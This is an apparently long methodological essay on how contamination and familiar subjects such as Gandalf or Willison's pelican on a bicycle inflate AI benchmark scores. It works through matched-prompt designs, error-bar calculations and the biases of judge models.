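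Changing the material also changed the models' rankings. GPT-4o beat the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA but lost to it on RepLiQA, and the larger of two Command R models showed the same reversal against the smaller. The larger models' advantage on familiar material evidently did not carry over to finding answers in a new document.

An invented document can end up in a model's training data once it is public. Monteiro and colleagues divided RepLiQA into five parts and withheld four of them at first. They treated the first part as leaked from May 2024, because testing commercial models meant sending it to the companies that ran them. They scheduled the other four for release between December 2024 and June 2025. All five parts have therefore been available for more than a year, and a model with a recent training cutoff may have learned any of them. The schedule protected the test for about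 a year, and anyone who wants the same protection today has to write new documents, which is slow. Each RepLiQA document took 1 to 1.5 hours to write and annotate, not counting research.

Monteiro and colleagues told RepLiQA's writers not to use language models and ran the documents through detection programs, but they acknowledge that some text may still have come from a model. Name generators can also produce real names. Nigeria has a Greenfield University, although the attack in the document is fictional. The facts are new, but a ransomware attack on a university is a familiar kind of story, and a model asked to write one could follow the usual pattern. RepLiQA is therefore better suited to questions about details than to a test of writing.

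### Counting combinations of skills

Recombination tests ask a model to combine things it has certainly learned. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing. A program picks one topic and k skills at random. The model must write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all k skills, and another model grades the text.

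One prompt required three sentences about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground. Yu and colleagues took more than seven minutes on average to answer such prompts themselves.

The number of possible prompts grows very quickly with k. With 100 skills and 100 topics, the number of ways to choose five skills and one topic is

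(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) × 100 = 7,528,752,000

or about 7.5 billion. That is not enough to prove that most combinations are new. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, the open text collection, has up to 50 billion sentences, which would be enough to hold every combination several times over.

Their argument rests on how rare each combination is. Let pₛ be the average frequency of a skill in the collection, pₜ the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a particular combination is

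pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

After removing the 17 most common skills, they estimate that pₛ is at most 0.0144 and pₜ at most 0.0022. For five skills this gives 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07, so at most about 7% of the combinations should appear anywhere in the collection.

GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen in training, those would account for only 7 of the 12 percentage points, so at least about 40% of its successes would have to be on new combinations. For six skills, the number of times a combination is expected to appear in training falls to 0.001. GPT-4's success rate was 8%, so nearly all of its successes would have to be on new combinations.

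The six-skill result is much more convincing than the five-skill one. Yu and colleagues began with 100 combinations at each level, and only about 39 of the five-skill combinations would be likely to contain none of the 17 common skills. A rate of 12% would then mean about five successes, too few to distinguish reliably from 7%. With six skills the successes are even fewer, perhaps three, but the rate is 80 times what the training data could explain. The result could still hold if GPT-4's private training data were considerably larger than RedPajama. It is less secure if certain skills tend to occur together, as they might in a rhetoric textbook, because Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs.

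Yu and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training a model on sample answers can still raise its scores somewhat, so they released only 10 of the skills and 10 of the topics.

### Random combinations in pictures

ConceptMix applies the same idea to image generators. It has 96 visual concepts in eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. A program picks an object and up to seven more concepts, which gives about 145 billion combinations. GPT-4o turns each selection into a prompt and rejects impossible combinations. It rejects a triangular person, for example, but allows a horse made of glass, because unrealistic pictures are part of the test.

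All eight generators in the study did worse as the number of concepts in a prompt grew. DALL-E 3 did best throughout, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost never drew everything correctly once a prompt had three concepts beyond the first object. Wu and colleagues trace the decline to training data. In a sample of 882 captions from LAION, the average caption mentioned only 2.75 of the eight categories.

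Training data may be part of the reason scores fall as pictures require more features, but scores would fall even if training data had no effect. A generator that gets each feature right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get every feature right in 64% of pictures that require two features and 17% of those that require eight.

These results date from 2024, and newer generators are far better at simple combinations. *EPIC* (2026), which reaches 90% on the original GenEval, describes that benchmark as "substantially saturated". Developers can also train a model on the kinds of combination a benchmark tests without using its prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) used 50,000 newly made training prompts for GenEval 2 and kept the 800 official ones for testing. For the original GenEval, it reports that no training prompt matched any of the 553 test prompts. The test prompts did not leak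 into training, but the model has practised this type of picture, so its score may be a weaker guide to how well it handles other types.

DynT2I-Eval goes further by having no fixed list of prompts. Wang and colleagues divided its 14,845 picture descriptions into six dimensions:

- subject
- logical constraints, such as counts and positions
- environment
- lighting and atmosphere
- camera and composition
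- medium or format

To test whether pictures match their prompts, a program combines one subject, one constraint and one element from the other four dimensions. For example, it might combine a heron, a count of exactly two, and a snowy car park. About 10¹² selections are valid. A language model then writes the chosen elements as a natural sentence, and a judge checks the picture against a checklist made from the same elements. Because the prompts keep changing, Wang and colleagues compare models in pairs on the same small batches of prompts and rank them by their wins, much as in chess ratings.

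### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A trillion combinations protect a test against item leakage, but they do not make its subjects unfamiliar. If a prompt combines herons and snow, the model may have trained on thousands of pictures of each, and only their arrangement is new. Such a prompt tests composition, but not how the model would draw a subject it has never learned.

The image generator Flux.2-Klein-9B ranked first of 12 models on DynT2I-Eval for matching the prompt, but it scored only 26.7 out of 100 on the hard prompts of SearchGen-Bench, which ask for subjects that generators often don't know. The two benchmarks compared mostly different models and scored them differently, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who saw only the DynT2I-Eval ranking would have no warning of the low SearchGen-Bench score.

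Familiar parts might also make a new combination easier to produce. When Yu and colleagues left out combinations that included common skills, GPT-4's rate of full marks fell from 24% to 12% with five skills and from 19% to 8% with six, but rose slightly with two to four. Familiarity may matter only when the task is hard, but with so few combinations the differences could also be due to chance.

This objection partly applies to invented subjects too. The tollock's horn, tail and blue skin must be familiar, because a prompt can use only words that the model has learned. But the model has to build the tollock from its description, whereas it has already learned the whole heron, including the shape of the beak and the way the neck bends, and needs only the name. Invented subjects are therefore better for measuring how much a famous character adds to a score, and random combinations are better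 for measuring composition.

### The pelican on a bicycle

An odd combination may become familiar because people use it as a test. For *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) chose his subject partly because he was fairly sure that no drawings of it existed in SVG, a format that describes a picture as code. He ran the prompt on 16 models, and most of the results were crude.

The test then became famous, and Willison's original reason for choosing the subject no longer holds. By late November 2026, Willison's page *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* held two years of results, often with several drawings per model. Other people had published their own pelicans, and Google had demonstrated Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which a pelican rides a bicycle around the company's campus. One programmer, Steve Cosman, tried to sabotage future training with a collection of mislabelled pictures,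 in which "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" is a bear on a snowboard. Willison (2026) describes the collection approvingly in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*.

People often ask Willison whether AI labs train for his test. He has argued that testing other animals and vehicles would expose labs that did. In November 2025, he also pointed out that even the best models still drew laughable pelicans, so any such training was going badly. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI. The argument about laughable pelicans no longer holds, because Willison now describes the pelicans from several leading models as good or even lovely.

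His own suspicion grew in April 2026, when a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) reports in a blog post that he then tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. That is some evidence against training on the pelican alone, but only slight evidence, because it rests on a few drawings judged by one person. Willison very much doubted that the small model was more useful overall. He wrote that better pelicans had mostly come from more useful models until then, but that this connection no longer held.

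In the larger experiment in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo looked for signs of recall as well as unusually high scores. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle face right, but this is weak evidence that the models had memorised one composition, because 60% of all the drawings in the experiment face right, as do 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. The pelican scenes also did not share an unusual set of details, whereas every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun.

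One alternative to a famous prompt is to use many prompts. Tom Gally, with help from Claude, wrote 30 of the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]" and ran them on nine models. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) gives examples such as an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer. The set would expose a lab that had trained its model only on pelicans, but not one that had trained it on animals and machines in general.

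Another response is to combine famous tests in one prompt. In April 2026 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) posted the result, which has all four in the right order, although early generators often failed to put even the horse on the astronaut. The picture is impressive as composition, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar material, because the horse on the astronaut and the pelican on the bicycle were already well-known test images.

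By November 2026 Willison had added a different task for the strongest models, an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. He published the prompt with the results, and within weeks he had run it on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

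## Estimating how much familiarity adds to a score

A test author can estimate inflation by writing three matched prompts for every scene in the test. The scene on the bridge would have these versions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Named | Gandalf, an old wizard with a grey beard and a pointed hat, stands on a narrow stone bridge over a chasm and raises his staff against the Balrog, a horned giant wreathed in fire. |
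| Described | An old wizard with a grey beard and a pointed hat stands on a narrow stone bridge over a chasm and raises his staff against a horned giant wreathed in fire. |
| Invented | An old ferrywoman with a white braid and a straw hat stands on a narrow rope bridge over a gorge and raises her oar against an antlered giant wreathed in smoke. |

The invented version leaves out the names Oda Merrin and the Tarrow so that it matches the described one. The named and described versions can share a checklist, as long as it covers only what both prompts state. An entry such as "looks like Ian McKellen" would test knowledge that only the named prompt requires. The author should also choose the scenes before running any model, because sorting prompts by score, as SearchGen-Bench does, widens the gap by itself.

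Suppose a model averages 80 on the named versions, 77 on the described ones and 65 on the invented ones. Each difference estimates something else:

| Difference | Points | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Named minus described | 3 | What the names add to a full description |
| Described minus invented | 12 | What the model gains from having learned the scene, even without the names, plus any difference in difficulty |
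| Named minus invented | 15 | Inflation, if the scenes are equally difficult |

The same design works for stories. If the prompts supply a source text, the author also needs a closed-book baseline.

### Recognising a scene without its names

The 3-point difference may understate how much knowing Gandalf helps. A model can recognise a famous scene from its description, so familiarity can raise the score on the described version too.

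He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested this with 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The image generator Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of them recognisably when the prompt was the character's name, and still drew about 48% recognisably when the prompt was a description of about 60 words that left out the name. GPT-4V judged whether the characters were recognisable and was right 82.5% of the time.

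Models may have produced some of those pictures without recognizing the character. A model that follows a full description of Batman's costume will draw something like Batman even if it has never learned the character. Much shorter prompts are better evidence of recognition. The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to produce Mario, although neither describes a red cap, a moustache or blue overalls. Five keywords that often accompany a character's name in LAION captions worked almost as well as the 60-word descriptions.

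A test author can look for the same kind of unrequested detail. In the film, Gandalf holds a sword and a staff on the bridge, but the described prompt doesn't mention the sword. If a model often adds it, the model has probably recognised the scene.

The wording of a description also affects the results. He and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how closely the generator's text encoder, the part that processes prompts, associated them with the character's name. The generator produced 24 of the 50 characters from the top-ranked descriptions and 16 from the bottom-ranked ones, so averaging over several descriptions of each scene is safer than relying on one.

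Refusals can distort the score for the named version. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026) gave six image generators 1,200 prompts each, and 40 of the 7,200 pictures are missing, all because two providers' safety filters blocked prompts about a Disney storefront. In a test built around famous franchises, the share of refused prompts could be much larger. If a service refused 10 of 100 named prompts and averaged 80 on the rest, counting refusals as zero would lower its score to 72 and cut the apparent inflation from 15 points to 7. It is better to drop all three versions of a refused scene and report the refusal rate separately.

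Some services also rewrite prompts to remove protected names, which turns the named version into something like the described one. When He and colleagues simulated this, the number of recognisable characters fell from about 30 to 14. An author who can't turn rewriting off may therefore underestimate how much the names add to a score.

### Checking that the scenes are equally difficult

Any extra difficulty in the invented scenes would look like inflation, so they need the same mix of colours, counts and positions as the familiar scenes, as in the tollock example. The mix still matters for newer generators. In the human ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected for GenEval 2, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time.

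In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured how much language models gained from the public release of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They wrote new questions to match part of the test, and some of the 20 models they tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. This comparison mainly concerns exposure to a public test rather than famous subjects, but it too relies on the two sets of questions being equally hard.

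To check this, they ran three older models whose training cutoffs fell before TruthfulQA came out. Neither set could have been in those models' training data, so a gap between a model's scores on the two sets would have indicated a difference in difficulty. The scores differed by only 1 to 3 points, but the uncertainty was as large as 8 points for one model, so the check could have missed a moderate difference.

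An author could do the same with a recently famous subject. An image generator from 2022 cannot have learned the heroine of *Fourth Wing*, which came out in 2023, so it should score about the same on scenes with her and on well-matched scenes with a character invented for the test. The generator must be good enough to draw some of the scenes, because scores near zero would be equal even if the scenes were poorly matched. This check is impossible for Gandalf, who was famous long before anyone trained an image generator.

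### A worked example with two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models draw the same 100 pairs of scenes, each with one named famous scene and one invented scene:

| | Famous | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 61 | 21 |
| Model B | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| A minus B | +6 | −9 | 15 |

If the scenes in each pair are equally difficult, familiarity adds 21 points to A's score and 6 to B's. A leads by 6 points on famous subjects, but B leads by 9 on unfamiliar ones.

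The 15-point difference between the gaps is more trustworthy than either gap alone. If the invented scenes were 5 points harder for both models, the true inflation would be 16 points for A and 1 for B, but the difference would still be 15. It would change only if the extra difficulty hurt one model more than the other, as it might if the invented scenes needed more counting and A was worse at counting than B.

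A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of prompt hides all this in one number. If f is the share of famous prompts, the scores are

A = 82f + 61(1 − f) = 61 + 21f

B = 76f + 70(1 − f) = 70 + 6f

The two models' scores are equal when 15f = 9, so they tie at 73.6 when 60% of the prompts have famous subjects. Model A scores higher than B above that share and lower below it. The benchmark's author may therefore have unknowingly decided the ranking by choosing the subjects.

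### How certain the gap is

A different set of 100 pairs would have given somewhat different averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population and calculating how much the result would vary between samples. Miller's formulas for comparing two models on the same questions work equally well for comparing one model's scores on paired prompts.

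For each pair, subtract the score on the unfamiliar scene from the score on the famous one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, then with 100 pairs

standard error = 30 / √100 = 3

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × 3, or about ± 6

A's gap is therefore between about 15 and 27 points, and B's is between about 0 and 12. This is strong evidence that familiarity helps A, but only borderline evidence that it helps B. Halving the interval to ± 3 would take nearly 400 pairs.

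The difference between the gaps has its own interval. If the two models' differences were unrelated, the standard error would be √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, which gives 15 ± 8. But the same scenes usually favour the famous version for both models, so the differences are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3 and the interval narrows to 15 ± 6. Both intervals are well above zero.

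The reversal in ranking is less certain because it requires both models' leads to be real. If each lead also has an interval of ± 6, A's lead of 6 points on famous subjects could be close to zero. If it were really 1 point, the models would tie when 90% of the prompts were about famous subjects, instead of 60%.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not if many scenes come from one franchise. A model that has learned Harry Potter well will probably do well on all ten Harry Potter scenes. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large after allowing for such groups. If the groups are all the same size, Miller's correction multiplies the standard error by

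√(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of scenes per group and r is the correlation between scenes in the same group. With ten scenes from each of ten franchises and r = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, and ± 6 becomes about ± 11. B's gap of 6 points would then be indistinguishable from zero. One scene from each of 100 franchises is a much better use of the same budget.

To compare more than two language models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model that gives each group of scenes its own random offset. It assumes that scenes are equally alike within every group, so it is only approximate if the Harry Potter scenes resemble each other more than scenes in other groups do.

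Drawing each scene several times also narrows the interval, because a generator's output varies from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, taking four answers per question halves the variance of the average. A similar reduction here would narrow ± 6 to about ± 4. But counting four pictures of each of 100 scenes as 400 separate scenes would make the interval too narrow.

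Published intervals are often too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 3 points here were too small by the same proportion, the true interval would be between ±10 and ±15 points.

### When users want famous subjects

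The fourth step of the argument is that people read a score as a measure of general ability. A benchmark designer could object that many people use image generators specifically to draw famous characters. For them, A's ability to draw Gandalf is as useful as skill with light or perspective, and subtracting its effect would make the score a worse guide to the images they will get.

This is a good objection to treating the score on unfamiliar subjects as the only real one. It does not justify whatever mix of prompts a benchmark happens to have. If a score is meant to predict how well a model will serve some group of users, its share of famous prompts should match theirs. With the same invented scores:

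| Use | Share of famous subjects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan-art website | 90% | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| A general image service | 30% | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| A publisher of new children's books | 10% | 63.1 | 70.6 |

The fan-art website should choose A and the publisher should choose B, but neither could tell this from a single average. Reporting the two scores separately lets each reader apply their own weights and requires no extra testing.

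The shares in this table are guesses, but a company that runs an image service could estimate its own from a sample of requests. It would need to sort the requests by how familiar a model is likely to be with their subjects, which is different from how often users ask for those subjects. More than two groups would be better, since familiarity varies continuously and a minor character from a famous film, for example, belongs in the middle.

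The intended use also affects what should count as a good picture. He and colleagues measure whether an output still serves the user by checking for general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. That might satisfy someone who needs a cheerful mouse for a party invitation, but not a Disney fan. Users who want famous characters often want them in new situations, so a benchmark for a fan-art website should include plenty of prompts like "Gandalf in the launderette", which a model could not satisfy just by recalling a still from a film.

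### A judge that knows the famous version

The calculations so far assume that the judge is equally accurate on famous and unfamiliar subjects. But a judge model also learned from training data, so its own familiarity with a subject can raise or lower a score.

Judges of text tend to favour what they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of experts and found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than the experts did. Judge models also gave higher ratings when the source document was more predictable, but the experts' ratings did not show this pattern. A judge might therefore give a story about Hogwarts a higher score just because of its subject.

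*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that this preference explains why models rate their own writing highly, because that writing is predictable to them. Predictability does not seem to be the whole explanation, since in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own outputs on a coding test when the comparison included only the most predictable outputs. The tasks in these studies were quite different from fiction, so the size of any advantage for famous characters is unknown.

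A judge may report what a famous subject usually looks like instead of what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they counted correctly 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

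Familiarity only partly explains these low scores. The models also got only 22% right on patterned grids that the researchers had made up, where one cell broke the pattern. Some of the counting was hard for people too, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure. The wrong answers are better evidence of familiarity's effect than the low scores, because so many of them gave the usual number.

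In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with easier counts and newer models. They made 554 pairs of images, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. People answered 98.9% of questions about the normal images correctly and 97.5% of those about the altered ones. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on altered images they gave the usual count. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest among the models on the normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. The models ran without extended reasoning, but turning it on for four of them raised accuracy by only about 4 points.

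The models gave the usual count about 65% of the time when an image lacked something, such as a fourth leg, compared with 22% to 36% when it had something extra. Mythical creatures were among the hardest subjects, and the models were only 29% accurate on altered images of them.

A judge's expectations can make familiarity seem to raise a generator's score when it doesn't. Suppose a generator leaves out the staff in 20% of its pictures of Gandalf and the oar in 20% of its pictures of the ferrywoman. If the judge overlooks 65% of the missing staffs and none of the missing oars, the staff scores 93 and the oar scores 80. The scores differ by 13 points even though the generator included both objects equally often. The 65% figure comes from counting legs and ears, so the rate for missing staffs could be very different.

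The same tendency lowers a famous subject's score when the prompt includes an unusual detail. If the prompt gives Gandalf a red umbrella, a judge may mark a correctly drawn umbrella as missing because Gandalf usually carries a staff. Generators also default to familiar details, so it is hard to separate the judge's errors from the generator's. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

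### A judge that doesn't know the obscure version

An obscure subject creates a different problem, because a judge cannot check a likeness it has never learned. *KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark of 322 real landmarks, animals and other subjects, gives the example of the Teufelsmauer, a rock formation in Germany. A common automatic score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, but that score may be meaningless if the scoring program has not learned what "Teufelsmauer" refers to.

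*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that models judging text struggle to grade answers to questions they could not answer themselves. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. If judges are similarly lenient with obscure characters, they will raise the score for unfamiliar subjects and hide some of the inflation from familiarity.

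This matters most when an author uses real but little-known characters and names them without describing them. When a scene is invented and fully described, the prompt contains everything on the checklist, so the judge needs no outside knowledge.

A judge can also become less accurate on newer models, as the original GenEval's object detector did. Kamath and colleagues found its scores within about 3 points of human ratings for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, but 9 to 18 points too low for Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Fame didn't cause these errors, since the prompts concern everyday objects, but the errors were uneven enough to change the ranking. GenEval scored Bagel about 3 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people rated Gemini about 5 points above Bagel.

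### References, checklists and human raters

Reference images help judges assess subjects they don't know. In *KITTEN*, people saw real pictures of each subject and rated the generated picture's faithfulness from 1 to 5. They answered a separate question about whether it followed the rest of the prompt. Asking separately is useful because one score can rise while the other falls. One generator that worked from reference pictures scored 4.22 for faithfulness, compared with 2.81 for its base model, but it followed the rest of the prompt in only 46.5% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the base model.

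GPT-4o-mini, a judge model that was given the same kind of references, had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings of faithfulness, compared with 0.51 for the best of the older automatic measures. It still made mistakes when comparing models of similar quality, and ranked the generator Flux below Stable Diffusion, while people ranked Flux higher.

References help less when the judge expects the wrong thing. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed models an altered image beside the original. This raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points, from 46.7%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 0.7 points and lowered the small open model Gemma 3 12B's by 8. The questions deliberately reminded the models of what is usual, so models might do better in ordinary judging. In a matched test, the author should supply references for both the famous and the invented scenes,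 or for neither. An illustrator could draw the reference for the ferrywoman.

Checklists make it harder for a judge to pass a picture just because it looks broadly like Gandalf. Soft-TIFA, the scoring method Kamath and colleagues propose for GenEval 2, puts one question about each feature to a judge model and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The score for the whole picture is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which one very low value can pull down sharply. If four features get 0.95 and a fifth gets 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.78 but the geometric mean is 0.61.

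Given one picture that people had passed and one they had failed, Soft-TIFA scored the passed picture higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time with the same judge model. Soft-TIFA also stayed closer to human judgment on generators released after the judge model.

The questions should be neutral, such as "What is the figure holding?" instead of "Is Gandalf holding his staff?", but neutral wording alone will probably not be enough. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in their questions made almost no difference, because the models recognised the parrot in the picture. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. Hiding the surroundings can help more. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing the background. Close-up views also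 helped both commercial models that Sun and colleagues tested, but they did little for the open models and often made them worse.

Human raters remain the best check, since they were almost perfect on the altered images in *CounterCount*. Raters should not know which model made a picture or what score the automatic judge gave it. In *T2LSC-Bench*, two people rated 420 pictures without seeing the automatic results, and the judge had passed half of the pictures they rated from each generator. Raters who know Tolkien will still recognize Gandalf, but they have less room to reward a picture for showing him if they answer one narrow question at a time.

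People can rate a random sample of the famous scenes and another of the invented ones, instead of every picture, to estimate the judge's error on each group. Only the difference between those errors affects the estimate of inflation. If the judge scores both groups 5 points too low, the gap between them is still right. If it scores famous scenes 3 points too high and invented ones 4 points too low, it overstates the gap by 7 points, and A's 21 points of inflation should be corrected to 14.
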